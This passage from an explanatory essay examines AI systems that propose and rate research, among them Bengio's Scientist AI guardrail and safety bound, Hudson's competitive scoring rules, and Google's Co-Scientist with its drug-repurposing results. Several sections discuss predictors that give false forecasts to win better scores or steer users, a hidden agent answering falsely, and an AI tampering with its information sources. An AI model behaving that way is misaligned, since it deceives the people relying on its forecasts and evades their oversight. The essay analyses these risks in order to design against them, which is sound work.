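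A companion model called the Explainer suggests statements that might account for the data, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this as a division of labour between a generator and an estimator. The generator can be creative and sometimes misleading, because only the estimator has to be neutral. In research, an untrustworthy model could therefore supply the ideas as long as a trustworthy one assessed them.

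Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume the Predictor will learn the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X" in fields where the data contain few verified facts. Developers could test this by asking the Predictor about the same claim in both forms, or by checking whether its answer changes when they paraphrase or translate the question.

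### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio founded LawZero to develop the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of a footballer to explain why accuracy alone is a risky goal. A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor rewarded for accurate forecasts has a similar incentive to make them come true whenever its answers affect events.

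The Predictor's training would therefore have to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it could depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of past data. Developers couldn't reward it for the effects of its answers or choose between versions by comparing how well their advice worked. They also couldn't train it on human approval, because a reader's approval is an effect of the answer. They could add the results of later experiments to the data for a new training run, as ordinary observations. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

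The formal definition swaps future outcomes that the past makes equally likely, such as heads and tails on a coin that has not been tossed. Training must treat Predictors the same way after the swap. A process that rewarded the Predictor for bringing about heads would fail this test. Bengio and colleagues concede that the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour alone. A laboratory that bought a Predictor would probably have to rely on the developer's account of how it was trained.

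The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release, and compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

increase in risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

If the increase reaches a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

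This guardrail could do some of the approver's work of stopping harmful research, though people would still have to define the harm and set the threshold. The calculation also relies on the assumption that not answering is safe, which is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe but not when a chemist asks whether a battery is about to catch fire.

### What the safety proof covers

Even without a reward for causing harm, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above an agreed limit. They prove that:

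P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The proof groups untrained Predictors, whose settings are still random, by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

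The proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem's value depends mainly on whether C and R are small. R may be small because some harms require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and errors with a common cause would occur together far more often. C may be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors.

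Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. The wider safety argument also assumes that answers that individually pass the guardrail don't together create an unacceptable risk.

The argument is a poor fit for research approval because a single wrong forecast that an experiment is safe could persuade a panel to approve it. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would derive from the training data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new electrolyte gives off a toxic gas, the ideal reasoner would miss the danger too. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, manipulated training data, interacting Predictors or agents built on top of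 a Predictor.

### When forecasts decide which experiment to run

Now suppose the laboratory uses an ordinary predictor and keeps training it on the accuracy of its forecasts. The chemists can run experiment A, which has a 60% chance of success, or experiment B, which has a 5% chance. They run the one with the higher forecast and can score only that forecast, because the other experiment never happens. The score is log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so zero is perfect and lower numbers are worse.

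| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Experiment run | Chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 5% (true) | A | 60% | −0.97 |
| 1% (false) | 5% (true) | B | 5% | −0.29 |

The false forecast earns a better score because B almost always fails and is therefore easier to predict. The laboratory loses most of its chance of success. Nobody runs A, so the laboratory never discovers that the forecast was false.

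*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) builds on a proof by Othman and Sandholm. They showed that no scoring rule can solve this problem for a single predictor if people always choose the option that looks best and the rule ignores which outcomes they prefer. The laboratory could instead reward the predictor for good outcomes, but it would then have to put a value on every outcome, which is hard to do well. It could also give every experiment some chance of being run, but then dangerous experiments could be run too.

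Hudson's solution is to make two or more predictors compete. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. In one version, the laboratory uses the more favourable forecast for each experiment. If both predictors forecast 1% for A and 5% for B, the laboratory runs B and both score zero. But either could do better by giving its honest forecast of 60% for A. The laboratory would then run A, and the honest predictor's expected accuracy would be −0.97, against −3.99 for the other, giving it an expected score of 3.02.

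Overselling doesn't help a predictor either. If one predictor gives B 90%, the laboratory runs B, and a rival that gave it 5% gains 2.88 on average. A predictor also gains nothing just by steering the laboratory towards an easy forecast, because that forecast is easier for its rival too.

Hudson proves that honest forecasts form an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the laboratory chooses the experiment it would choose if it knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that ignore which outcomes people prefer, only zero-sum competition can achieve this for every set of preferences, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

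The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which two real systems trained on different data would not. The incentive is also weak for experiments that nobody runs. If A goes ahead either way, a predictor can say 3% for B instead of 5% without penalty. This would matter if the chemists used low forecasts to discard ideas permanently. The chemists could choose at random among the experiments they would be willing to run, which would reward honest forecasts for all of those experiments without requiring anyone to run a dangerous one.

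Vague proposals give a predictor another way to influence the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. If the predictor forecasts that the diner won't enjoy the meal, the diner might order something cheap and make the forecast come true. A research proposal would need to specify the procedure in enough detail that the forecast couldn't change how people carry it out.

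Hudson tested the method in a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the predictors' forecasts for the chosen action improved, but their forecasts across all actions improved at first and then got worse. The user's results levelled off without competition but kept improving with it. A second test started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the user's choice. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive to manipulate, an approach Hudson compares to training only on historical data.

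Scientist AI's Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data, so training would not reward it for a false forecast for A. The incentive would return if developers used the results of forecasts that had guided people's choices to update the Predictor or to decide which version to keep. Hudson also lists economic competition as a possible source of the problem. If laboratories buy the predictor with the best track record, a product that steers its customers towards predictable failures could outsell its rivals without anyone intending it.

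Honest mistakes can do similar damage. If the Predictor wrongly gives A a 1% chance, the chemists won't run it and the mistake won't show up in later data. Occasionally running an experiment with a low forecast would help catch such errors.

A forecast can also affect whether an experiment succeeds. Suppose the laboratory gives its best technician to any project with a forecast of at least 50%. These projects succeed 70% of the time, and the others 30%. Either 70% or 30% would then be a correct forecast. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold chooses between them, not the Predictor. The scaffold asks how likely success would be if it released each answer, then uses an explicit rule that people can audit to choose among the answers that would be correct if released. It would help the panel to see both numbers, since the gap shows how much the technician matters.

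*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests another approach, which is to ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions about the Predictor's own outputs is an open problem.

### Whether the whole loop is an agent

A system can pursue a goal even if the Predictor inside it only answers questions. A program that only rates chess moves becomes part of a chess-playing system if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Similarly, a scaffold could ask the Predictor which of 1,000 actions is most likely to produce a better battery, carry out the top one and ask again.

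Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor is not. They want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described work on such an agent, which would choose actions by asking the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio expects a modified form of training to give this agent the same kind of guarantees, but the proof published that July doesn't cover it.

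A predictor still differs in an important way from an agent trained on outcomes. Suppose the chemists start rejecting every proposal that mentions a certain solvent. A proposer trained to get its experiments approved would learn to leave the solvent out of the text. The Predictor's estimate of whether the experiment will work should not change with the chemists' reactions unless those reactions change the experiment itself.

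The research cycle is harder to classify as non-agentic than the Predictor alone. Fornasiere and colleagues judge agency by what a system can do, how strongly it favours some outcomes over others, and how intelligent it is. They say that Scientist AI neither performs experiments nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. This describes the Predictor better than the cycle, which chooses experiments for the new information they would provide and adds the results to its data.

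*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that feeding the AI's own outputs and new observations into its next question could turn it into an agent. An AI that designs experiments might also find ways to tamper with its sources of information. Bengio's team would guard against this by excluding such tampering from the experiments and having the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

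How much of an agent the cycle is therefore depends partly on the people in it. If the chemists simply run whichever experiments are expected to yield the most information, the cycle as a whole could be an agent that pursues information, even though it is made of parts that are not agents themselves. The chemists direct the cycle when they turn down informative experiments because of cost, danger or lack of interest.

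### Whether learning about causes requires action

Critics also doubt that a system can learn what causes what without acting. Suppose published data show lower resistance in cells with coated electrodes. The coating may be the cause, or the cause may be cleaner equipment in the laboratories that can afford coatings. If both explanations predict the same published data, reading another hundred papers of this kind won't help decide between them. Making coated and uncoated cells with the same equipment could.

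Scientist AI has some ways around this. It can learn from experiments that other people have already done, and it can use general assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the same causal laws hold in the past and the future. Where the data can't separate two theories, the Predictor should give weight to both and report its uncertainty. Their argument that the Predictor becomes accurate requires data that reveal more and more about the world's causal structure, and more papers with the same flaw would not provide that.

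New experiments in the research cycle fill the gap. So the objection shows that someone must act, but not that the AI must. But leaving this to people takes time. A laboratory whose AI runs its own experiments might learn faster, which would put pressure on its competitors to shorten their approval step.

### Whether the safeguards survive superhuman ability

A very capable Predictor might contain a hidden agent that answers accurately except where a false answer would serve its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives several reasons to think this is unlikely. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan. Each consistent question has only one correct probability, so a hidden agent couldn't choose among equally correct answers. The system also assigns higher initial probability to theories with shorter descriptions. Each extra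 bit halves that probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely.

These arguments have gaps. A hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question, so Bengio's team suggests leaving out any reference to the AI. The preference for short descriptions applies to theories about the world, but a hidden agent could also form in the neural network that does the calculations. Bengio and colleagues respond that the Explainer must put its reasons into ordinary language and the Predictor must assess each step, which makes a hidden agenda harder to sustain. They concede that the network might hold knowledge that is never expressed in words, and for that case they rely on the argument that dangerous patterns of error are rare.

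Even an honest answer could be dangerous. If someone asks for the steps most likely to cure a disease, the best answer might include building a powerful AI agent, or using a procedure with a side effect that no human reviewer would spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recognises that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of agents, and relies partly on guardrails to block harmful plans. But the guardrails use the same kind of Predictor that produces the plans, so both could miss the same hazard.

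Reviewers who can't follow the science could still check the Predictor's record, but this would be slow. The battery laboratory runs 20 experiments a year. If the Predictor gave each one a 70% chance of success and was right, about 14 would succeed, though anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. If the true chance were only 50%, the total would still fall in that range more than half the time. Twenty results would give reviewers almost no evidence about whether an explosion risk predicted to be one in 10,000 was really one in 100.

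The design may also arrive too late to compete with other advanced AI. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replies that developers could reuse most of their techniques and data, and that the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches at once. In the meantime, Bengio's team suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails, though they don't expect these to be perfectly reliable.

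## Generating and ranking a list of hypotheses

Unlike a predictor, which can only rate the ideas it is given, Google's Co-Scientist also generates them. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of programs built on Google's Gemini models writes, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Google first described the system in a preprint in February 2025, and the Nature paper followed in May 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system can explore thousands of research directions, so most of the selection happens before any human sees a proposal.

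### One request, from goal to list

Suppose the battery chemists ask Co-Scientist how to lower the resistance between the electrode and the solid electrolyte. They add that the cell must work at 25 °C and that the materials must be cheap. They can also supply their own ideas as a starting point. A supervisor program turns the request into a plan and divides the work among six specialised agents.

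The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. It can also simulate a debate between experts and write up the resulting idea. The Reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, like a journal referee. It might split the hypothesis "an oxide coating lowers the resistance" into the assumptions that a chemical layer causes the resistance and that the coating survives repeated charging, then check both against published work. Google DeepMind reports that most of the system's computation goes into checks like these.

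The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses. If 40 of them propose oxide coatings, they form one cluster, and the system can direct more of its effort to other ideas.

The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time. For strong candidates, it simulates a debate of several turns before picking a winner, while weaker ones get a single quick comparison. Choosing the better of two proposals is easier than scoring each one out of ten consistently. But 1,000 hypotheses make 499,500 pairs, so the system compares only some pairs and estimates the overall ranking from the results.

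The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. Each new version enters the tournament alongside the original and must beat it to replace it, which protects good ideas from bad revisions. The Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. If reviewers often object that coatings crack, for example, the next round of hypotheses should address cracking.

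After several rounds, the Meta-review agent writes an overview for the chemists, with the leading hypotheses, the reasons for them and experiments to test them. The chemists can comment and start another round, or choose what to take to the laboratory. That last choice doesn't technically require a human. *No. 023* (Torres, 2026) lists an August 2026 paper in which Google extended the system to complete research cycles, including operating laboratory equipment.

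### What an Elo rating measures

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32. A should therefore win 1/1.32, or about 76%, of its comparisons with B. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

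After each comparison, the system updates both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. With K = 32, the favourite in the example gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. An upset moves the ratings more because it is stronger evidence that they were wrong.

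An Elo rating measures how often the system's own judge prefers a hypothesis to others in the same tournament, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any expected win rate, so a rating of 1,600 has no meaning outside its tournament. Some hypothesis would rank first even if all 1,000 in a tournament were poor, so the battery panel couldn't use Elo ratings alone to decide that none of this quarter's proposals deserved funding. A predictor's forecasts might at least suggest that.

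Luck also affects the ranking when each hypothesis is compared only a few times. If 1,000 equally good hypotheses each had five comparisons decided by chance, about 31 would win all five, enough to fill the chemists' list. Co-Scientist reduces this problem by giving the leading hypotheses more comparisons, in which those that led by luck tend to drop in the ranking.

More comparisons don't correct a bias in the judge. If it scores proposals that cite many papers too highly, those proposals will keep winning, and the Evolution agent will learn from the criticisms to produce more of them. The judge acts as the overseer in Co-Scientist, and Ryan Carey raised the same danger about approval-directed agents, warning that a search through many options finds the ones that the model of the overseer overrates.

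Google checked the ratings in several ways, the first using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with known answers. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, report that answers with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be correct. This is evidence that the judge can recognise sound reasoning. But a GPQA question contains what an expert needs to answer it, while the value of a research proposal depends partly on facts that nobody knows yet.

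For the second check, seven experts wrote 15 open research goals in their own fields and their best guesses at solutions. Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher Elo ratings than those of other AI models, and overtook the experts' guesses as the system spent longer on them. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because they came from automated comparisons. Co-Scientist had revised its hypotheses over many rounds to win such comparisons, while the experts had not revised their guesses this way. Gottweis and Natarajan describe the quality as "self-rated".

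Experts then compared the outputs for 11 of the goals. They preferred Co-Scientist's outputs to those of other models and thought Co-Scientist's had more potential for novelty and impact. Their preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, although Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small. The experts judged the proposals before anyone had carried out the research, so the agreement suggests that the ranking reflects what experts like. If experts in a field tend to overrate a fashionable theory, a ranking that agrees with them will also place it too high.

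### Choosing leukaemia drugs

Laboratory experiments provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In Google's first case, Co-Scientist looked for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, among drugs developed for other purposes. Experts picked five of 30 top-ranked candidates to test, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The battery panel also had to choose five out of 30.

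Five results leave the success rate very uncertain. If every candidate of this kind had the same chance of working, three successes in five would be compatible with any chance between about 15% and 95%. The results also don't show how much the experts contributed and how much the ranking did. The experts may have picked the best five of the 30, or perhaps 18 of the 30 would have worked and any five would have done about as well. To find out, the researchers would have to test some candidates that the experts passed over. They would also have to test some that never reached the list in order to judge the ranking.

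Even then, a small experiment would detect only a large difference. Suppose the researchers tested five rejected candidates and one of them worked, compared with three of the experts' choices. If the experts had chosen no better than chance, a gap at least that large in their favour would still occur 26% of the time.

Co-Scientist also proposed three candidates that were new for this disease. Gottweis and Natarajan show results for one of them, KIRA6, which reduced the survival of a leukaemia cell line at doses they consider clinically relevant. According to Nature Asia, the system has since proposed drug combinations for the disease. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

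### Five targets for liver fibrosis

The second case compared the AI's suggestions with a scientist's in a search for drug targets for liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, led the work, which *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The team asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the epigenome, the chemical marks and packaging that help control which genes are active. Co-Scientist suggested three types of protein as drug targets, and Peltz chose two more after reviewing the literature.

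The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue that they had grown from human stem cells and exposed to a signal that causes scarring.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Less scarring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | Yes, with all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | No, and the drug was toxic to the cells |
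| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | No |

Two of the AI's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. If exactly two of the five targets were good, and Peltz and the AI were equally skilled at finding them, both good targets would be among the AI's three 30% of the time. The result looks stronger when counted by drug, since four of the AI's five drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but three of the AI's drugs target BRD4 and so test the same idea.

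Peltz's choices were reasonable. Drugs against EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, and SMARCA2/4 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) explains that Peltz picked candidates for their prominence in the fibrosis literature, while one of the AI's successful drugs had appeared in only a handful of papers on the disease. This suggests that an AI's ranked list could help by including obscure leads that a scientist doesn't have time to follow up, though the evidence comes from only one scientist and two choices.

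Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, became the best-known result. Guan and colleagues report that it reduced the changes in how the cells packaged their DNA by 91%. This figure doesn't measure the reduction in scarring, and the BRD4 drug also blocked fibrosis even though it reduced the same changes by only 43%. Vorinostat had already reduced fibrosis in rodents, so the idea was not entirely new. The organoids lack immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

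The failed target shows why a panel should ask for the complete list of what was tried. In February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan presented a chart of treatments from this project and wrote that all those Co-Scientist suggested had shown promising activity. The full paper, published that September, includes the DNMT1 drug that didn't work. Someone who saw only the chart would have put the success rate at 100%, when it was two targets in three.

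The fibrosis case is quite a limited test of human approval. Peltz's team chose the general subject, which probably mattered a great deal, but nobody had to choose among the AI's three targets because the team could test them all. The experiment compared a human's proposals with an AI's, and it can't show whether Peltz would have rejected DNMT1 or, worse, HDAC.

### An answer the researchers already knew

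In the third case, researchers at Imperial College London had done the experiments before Co-Scientist proposed the hypothesis. They had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matters because such transfers can spread antibiotic resistance. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. The researchers had found that the pieces can use tails from many different phages. Before the finding was public, they asked Co-Scientist how the same pieces of DNA could exist in so many species, and it proposed the same explanation.

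This is impressive as a test of generating hypotheses, since the system had to put the explanation together from earlier publications. But it doesn't test how well people choose which hypothesis deserves months of laboratory work, because the researchers had already done that work and could recognise the right answer. They also knew that the question had an interesting answer, while the battery chemists may be asking about an effect that doesn't exist.

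A laboratory could use the same method to test how well reviewers select hypotheses. It would collect perhaps 20 questions whose answers other groups had found but not yet published, have the AI produce a list of hypotheses for each, and ask reviewers who didn't know the answers to choose. Using many questions instead of one would let the laboratory measure how often the correct hypothesis reached the list, how high it ranked and how often the reviewers picked it.

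### A narrow range of ideas

These cases all concerned whether particular ideas were good, but a list can also fail by leaving out whole types of idea. When Bisht and colleagues asked for ten hypotheses extending one paper, they got only about three distinct ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) examines a broader kind of sameness, whether language models favour certain types of research even when the topics differ.

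One study started with 11,683 published papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications. For each paper, the study identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. It gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each for a new idea. It then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven types of motive and seven types of method.

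One motive for an idea is to bridge two disconnected areas of research. This motive accounted for 12.1% of human ideas but 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The corresponding method, merging existing approaches into one, accounted for 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. In the battery laboratory, a typical example would be combining an oxide coating from one group of papers with a glass electrolyte from another.

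In a list of 30 proposals, about four would have the bridging motive at the human rate, and between 14 and 19 at the models' rates. The proposals might still look varied because they could bridge different pairs of topics, so a laboratory that clustered them by subject to remove duplicates could miss the repeated motive.

Some types of idea would be scarce. Chen and colleagues sorted ideas by their main operation in a closer look at two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing a faulty component or assumption with a better one was the main operation in 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models' ideas. If each proposal were an independent draw at those rates, a list of 30 would contain no such idea about 6% of the time if humans wrote it and 76% of the time if these models did. The chemists might never notice the gap, since each proposal could be sensible.

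An automatic rater scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas slightly higher than those in the human papers for how precisely they identified a limiting factor, but the model's ideas were concentrated in fewer types. A reviewer who marks proposals one at a time could therefore give every one a high score and still approve an unbalanced research programme.

Extended reasoning didn't bring the models' ideas closer to the human mix either. When Chen and colleagues turned it on in two models, the share of bridging motives rose from 49.7% to 71.1% in one and from 52.2% to 59.1% in the other. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also didn't help.

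The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Asking for one idea based on several papers encourages the models to combine them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they reworded the request. The human ideas also come from finished papers, and researchers often revise their account of why they did a project after they see the results. Journals reject projects that didn't work out, whereas the models had to propose something before any experiment. A language model also helped extract the human ideas from the papers. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models compared, sorted all the ideas, though its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

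Chen and colleagues tested single requests to general-purpose models. Systems like Co-Scientist, which use clustering and repeated criticism, might do better, or they might do worse if the judge also favors combinations, because the tournament would then increase the share of combinations in the list. A laboratory can check by labelling the motives of a sample of hypotheses from before and after the ranking and comparing the share of each kind. The mix in published papers isn't ideal, and some fields may need more bridging than people provide. But the panel should at least know when more than half of a list has the same kind of motive.

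### Designing the list

A proposer's developers must decide how long the list should be. A panel with 60 hours could give two hours to each of 30 proposals or 36 minutes to each of 100. The longer list offers more choice, but its value depends on how well the panel can judge a proposal in 36 minutes.

The list's cutoff is often arbitrary. If the 30th hypothesis leads the 31st by ten Elo points, the judge would be expected to prefer it only 51% of the time, which is little reason to exclude the 31st. A better system would end the list at a large gap in the ratings, if there is one, or fill the last few places by lot from hypotheses with similar ratings. A lottery would also give the laboratory some information about the hypotheses just below the cutoff.

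A list of only the highest-rated hypotheses may contain many versions of one idea. Suppose five coating proposals all depend on the theory that a chemical layer causes the resistance. The theory has a 40% chance of being right, and the proposals all succeed if it is right and all fail otherwise. Five other proposals depend on five unrelated theories, and each has a 25% chance of success. The chance that at least one proposal succeeds is 40% for the first group and about 76% for the second.

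| Five proposals chosen | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All depend on one theory | 2.00 | 40% |
| Each depends on a different theory | 1.25 | 76% |

The varied set has a lower average quality but is nearly twice as likely to produce a working battery. A laboratory that needs one good result should prefer it, while one that benefits from every success might choose the coatings. The panel can make that choice only if the list contains both. A simple way to keep the list varied is to limit the number of places for each cluster, and the findings of Chen and colleagues suggest also limiting the number for each type of idea. However, a cluster of poor hypotheses shouldn't get places just for being unusual.

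People can't correct the ranking if they never see what it excluded. Suppose Co-Scientist rejects a sulphide electrolyte because papers report that it reacts with moist air. The chemists might know that their sealed, dry workspace solves this problem. They could object if they saw a short reason for the rejection, such as "reacts with moisture", rather than only a rank.

Each quarter, the chemists could read a random ten of the 970 rejected proposals, since nobody could read them all. If 10% of the rejected proposals deserved a place on the list, a sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 10%, so the laboratory would need to combine samples from several quarters. The chemists should probably read the proposals without knowing their ratings, since a low rating could make a good proposal look worse.

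Hypotheses excluded for safety reasons need different treatment. Google DeepMind built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information. Showing the whole panel a method for making a toxic gas would spread the information the classifiers are meant to limit. The laboratory could instead report how many hypotheses the classifiers removed and let a specially trained reviewer examine those hypotheses.

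Finally, the designer can let people add their own hypotheses to the list. Co-Scientist accepts a scientist's ideas at the start, but they must then pass its reviews and compete in its tournament. Automated comparisons rated experts' best guesses below Co-Scientist's most refined hypotheses, but nobody has shown that the experts' ideas would have done worse in the laboratory. A designer could avoid relying on those comparisons by reserving some places on the list for people's proposals and formatting all entries the same way, so that the panel judges the ideas without knowing who wrote them.

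Reserving places for people would also widen the range of ideas. If five of the 30 proposals came from people and the other 25 from models like the two that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the expected number of "replace" ideas would rise from about 0.3 to 0.7. The chemists should write their entries before they read the AI's list, because otherwise they may produce variations on it.

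## How well people and models judge research before it is done

Once the panel has the list, the value of its choice depends on judging accuracy, ρ, which is the correlation between a reviewer's estimates of the proposals' worth and their actual worth. At ρ = 1 the chemists would rank all 30 proposals correctly, and at ρ = 0 their choice of five would be no better on average than a random draw.

Measuring ρ takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the proposals that reviewers disliked as well as the ones they liked. A group at Stanford University has done this on a reasonable scale for research on language models.

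### Carrying out the ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, first compared human and AI research ideas on paper. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Some of the researchers wrote ideas, and a program built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others. Other researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing who had written what. They rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

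Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers named the topics they preferred and were then randomly assigned an idea. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper, and four or five new reviewers scored it, again without knowing where the idea came from.

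| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Overall, the AI ideas initially scored 0.8 points higher than the human ideas and ended 0.6 points lower, though with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. A panel that had preferred AI ideas because of their initial scores would have gained nothing, and may have chosen worse projects.

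For a panel that chooses individual proposals, it matters more that an idea's score on paper barely predicted its score after the research was done. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second reviewers less.

With so few projects, the 95% range for ρ runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ones, so both results are consistent with zero but also with a modest accuracy of 0.3. The final scores are also opinions, and the noise in them would lower the correlation even if the first reviewers had judged well. But the data would be very surprising if reviewers were highly accurate.

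The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. People who read only the idea often scored it on the assumption that the method would work, though one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". People who read the finished paper could see whether it had worked. They also complained about missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had mostly overlooked. Some of those faults were probably visible in the original plans, so the first reviewers missed them partly because they lacked information and partly because they paid too little attention to the experiments.

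Reviewers can also rate a proposal highly for work that won't be done. One AI idea included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. The same thing happened to five other AI ideas and to none of the human ones. Leaving out all six didn't change the main result. In the battery laboratory, a plan to charge 50 cells 1,000 times looks better than a plan to charge five cells 100 times, even if the laboratory has equipment only for the second.

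The study has limits besides its size. All the ideas were about prompting (ways of instructing a language model), and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. This difference might have hurt the AI ideas, although reviewers gave both groups almost identical marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original plan.

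### When independent panels judge the same work

The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, so few laboratories could repeat the exercise. Checking whether two groups of reviewers agree about the same submissions takes much less work. Agreement doesn't prove that both groups are right, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong or they want different things.

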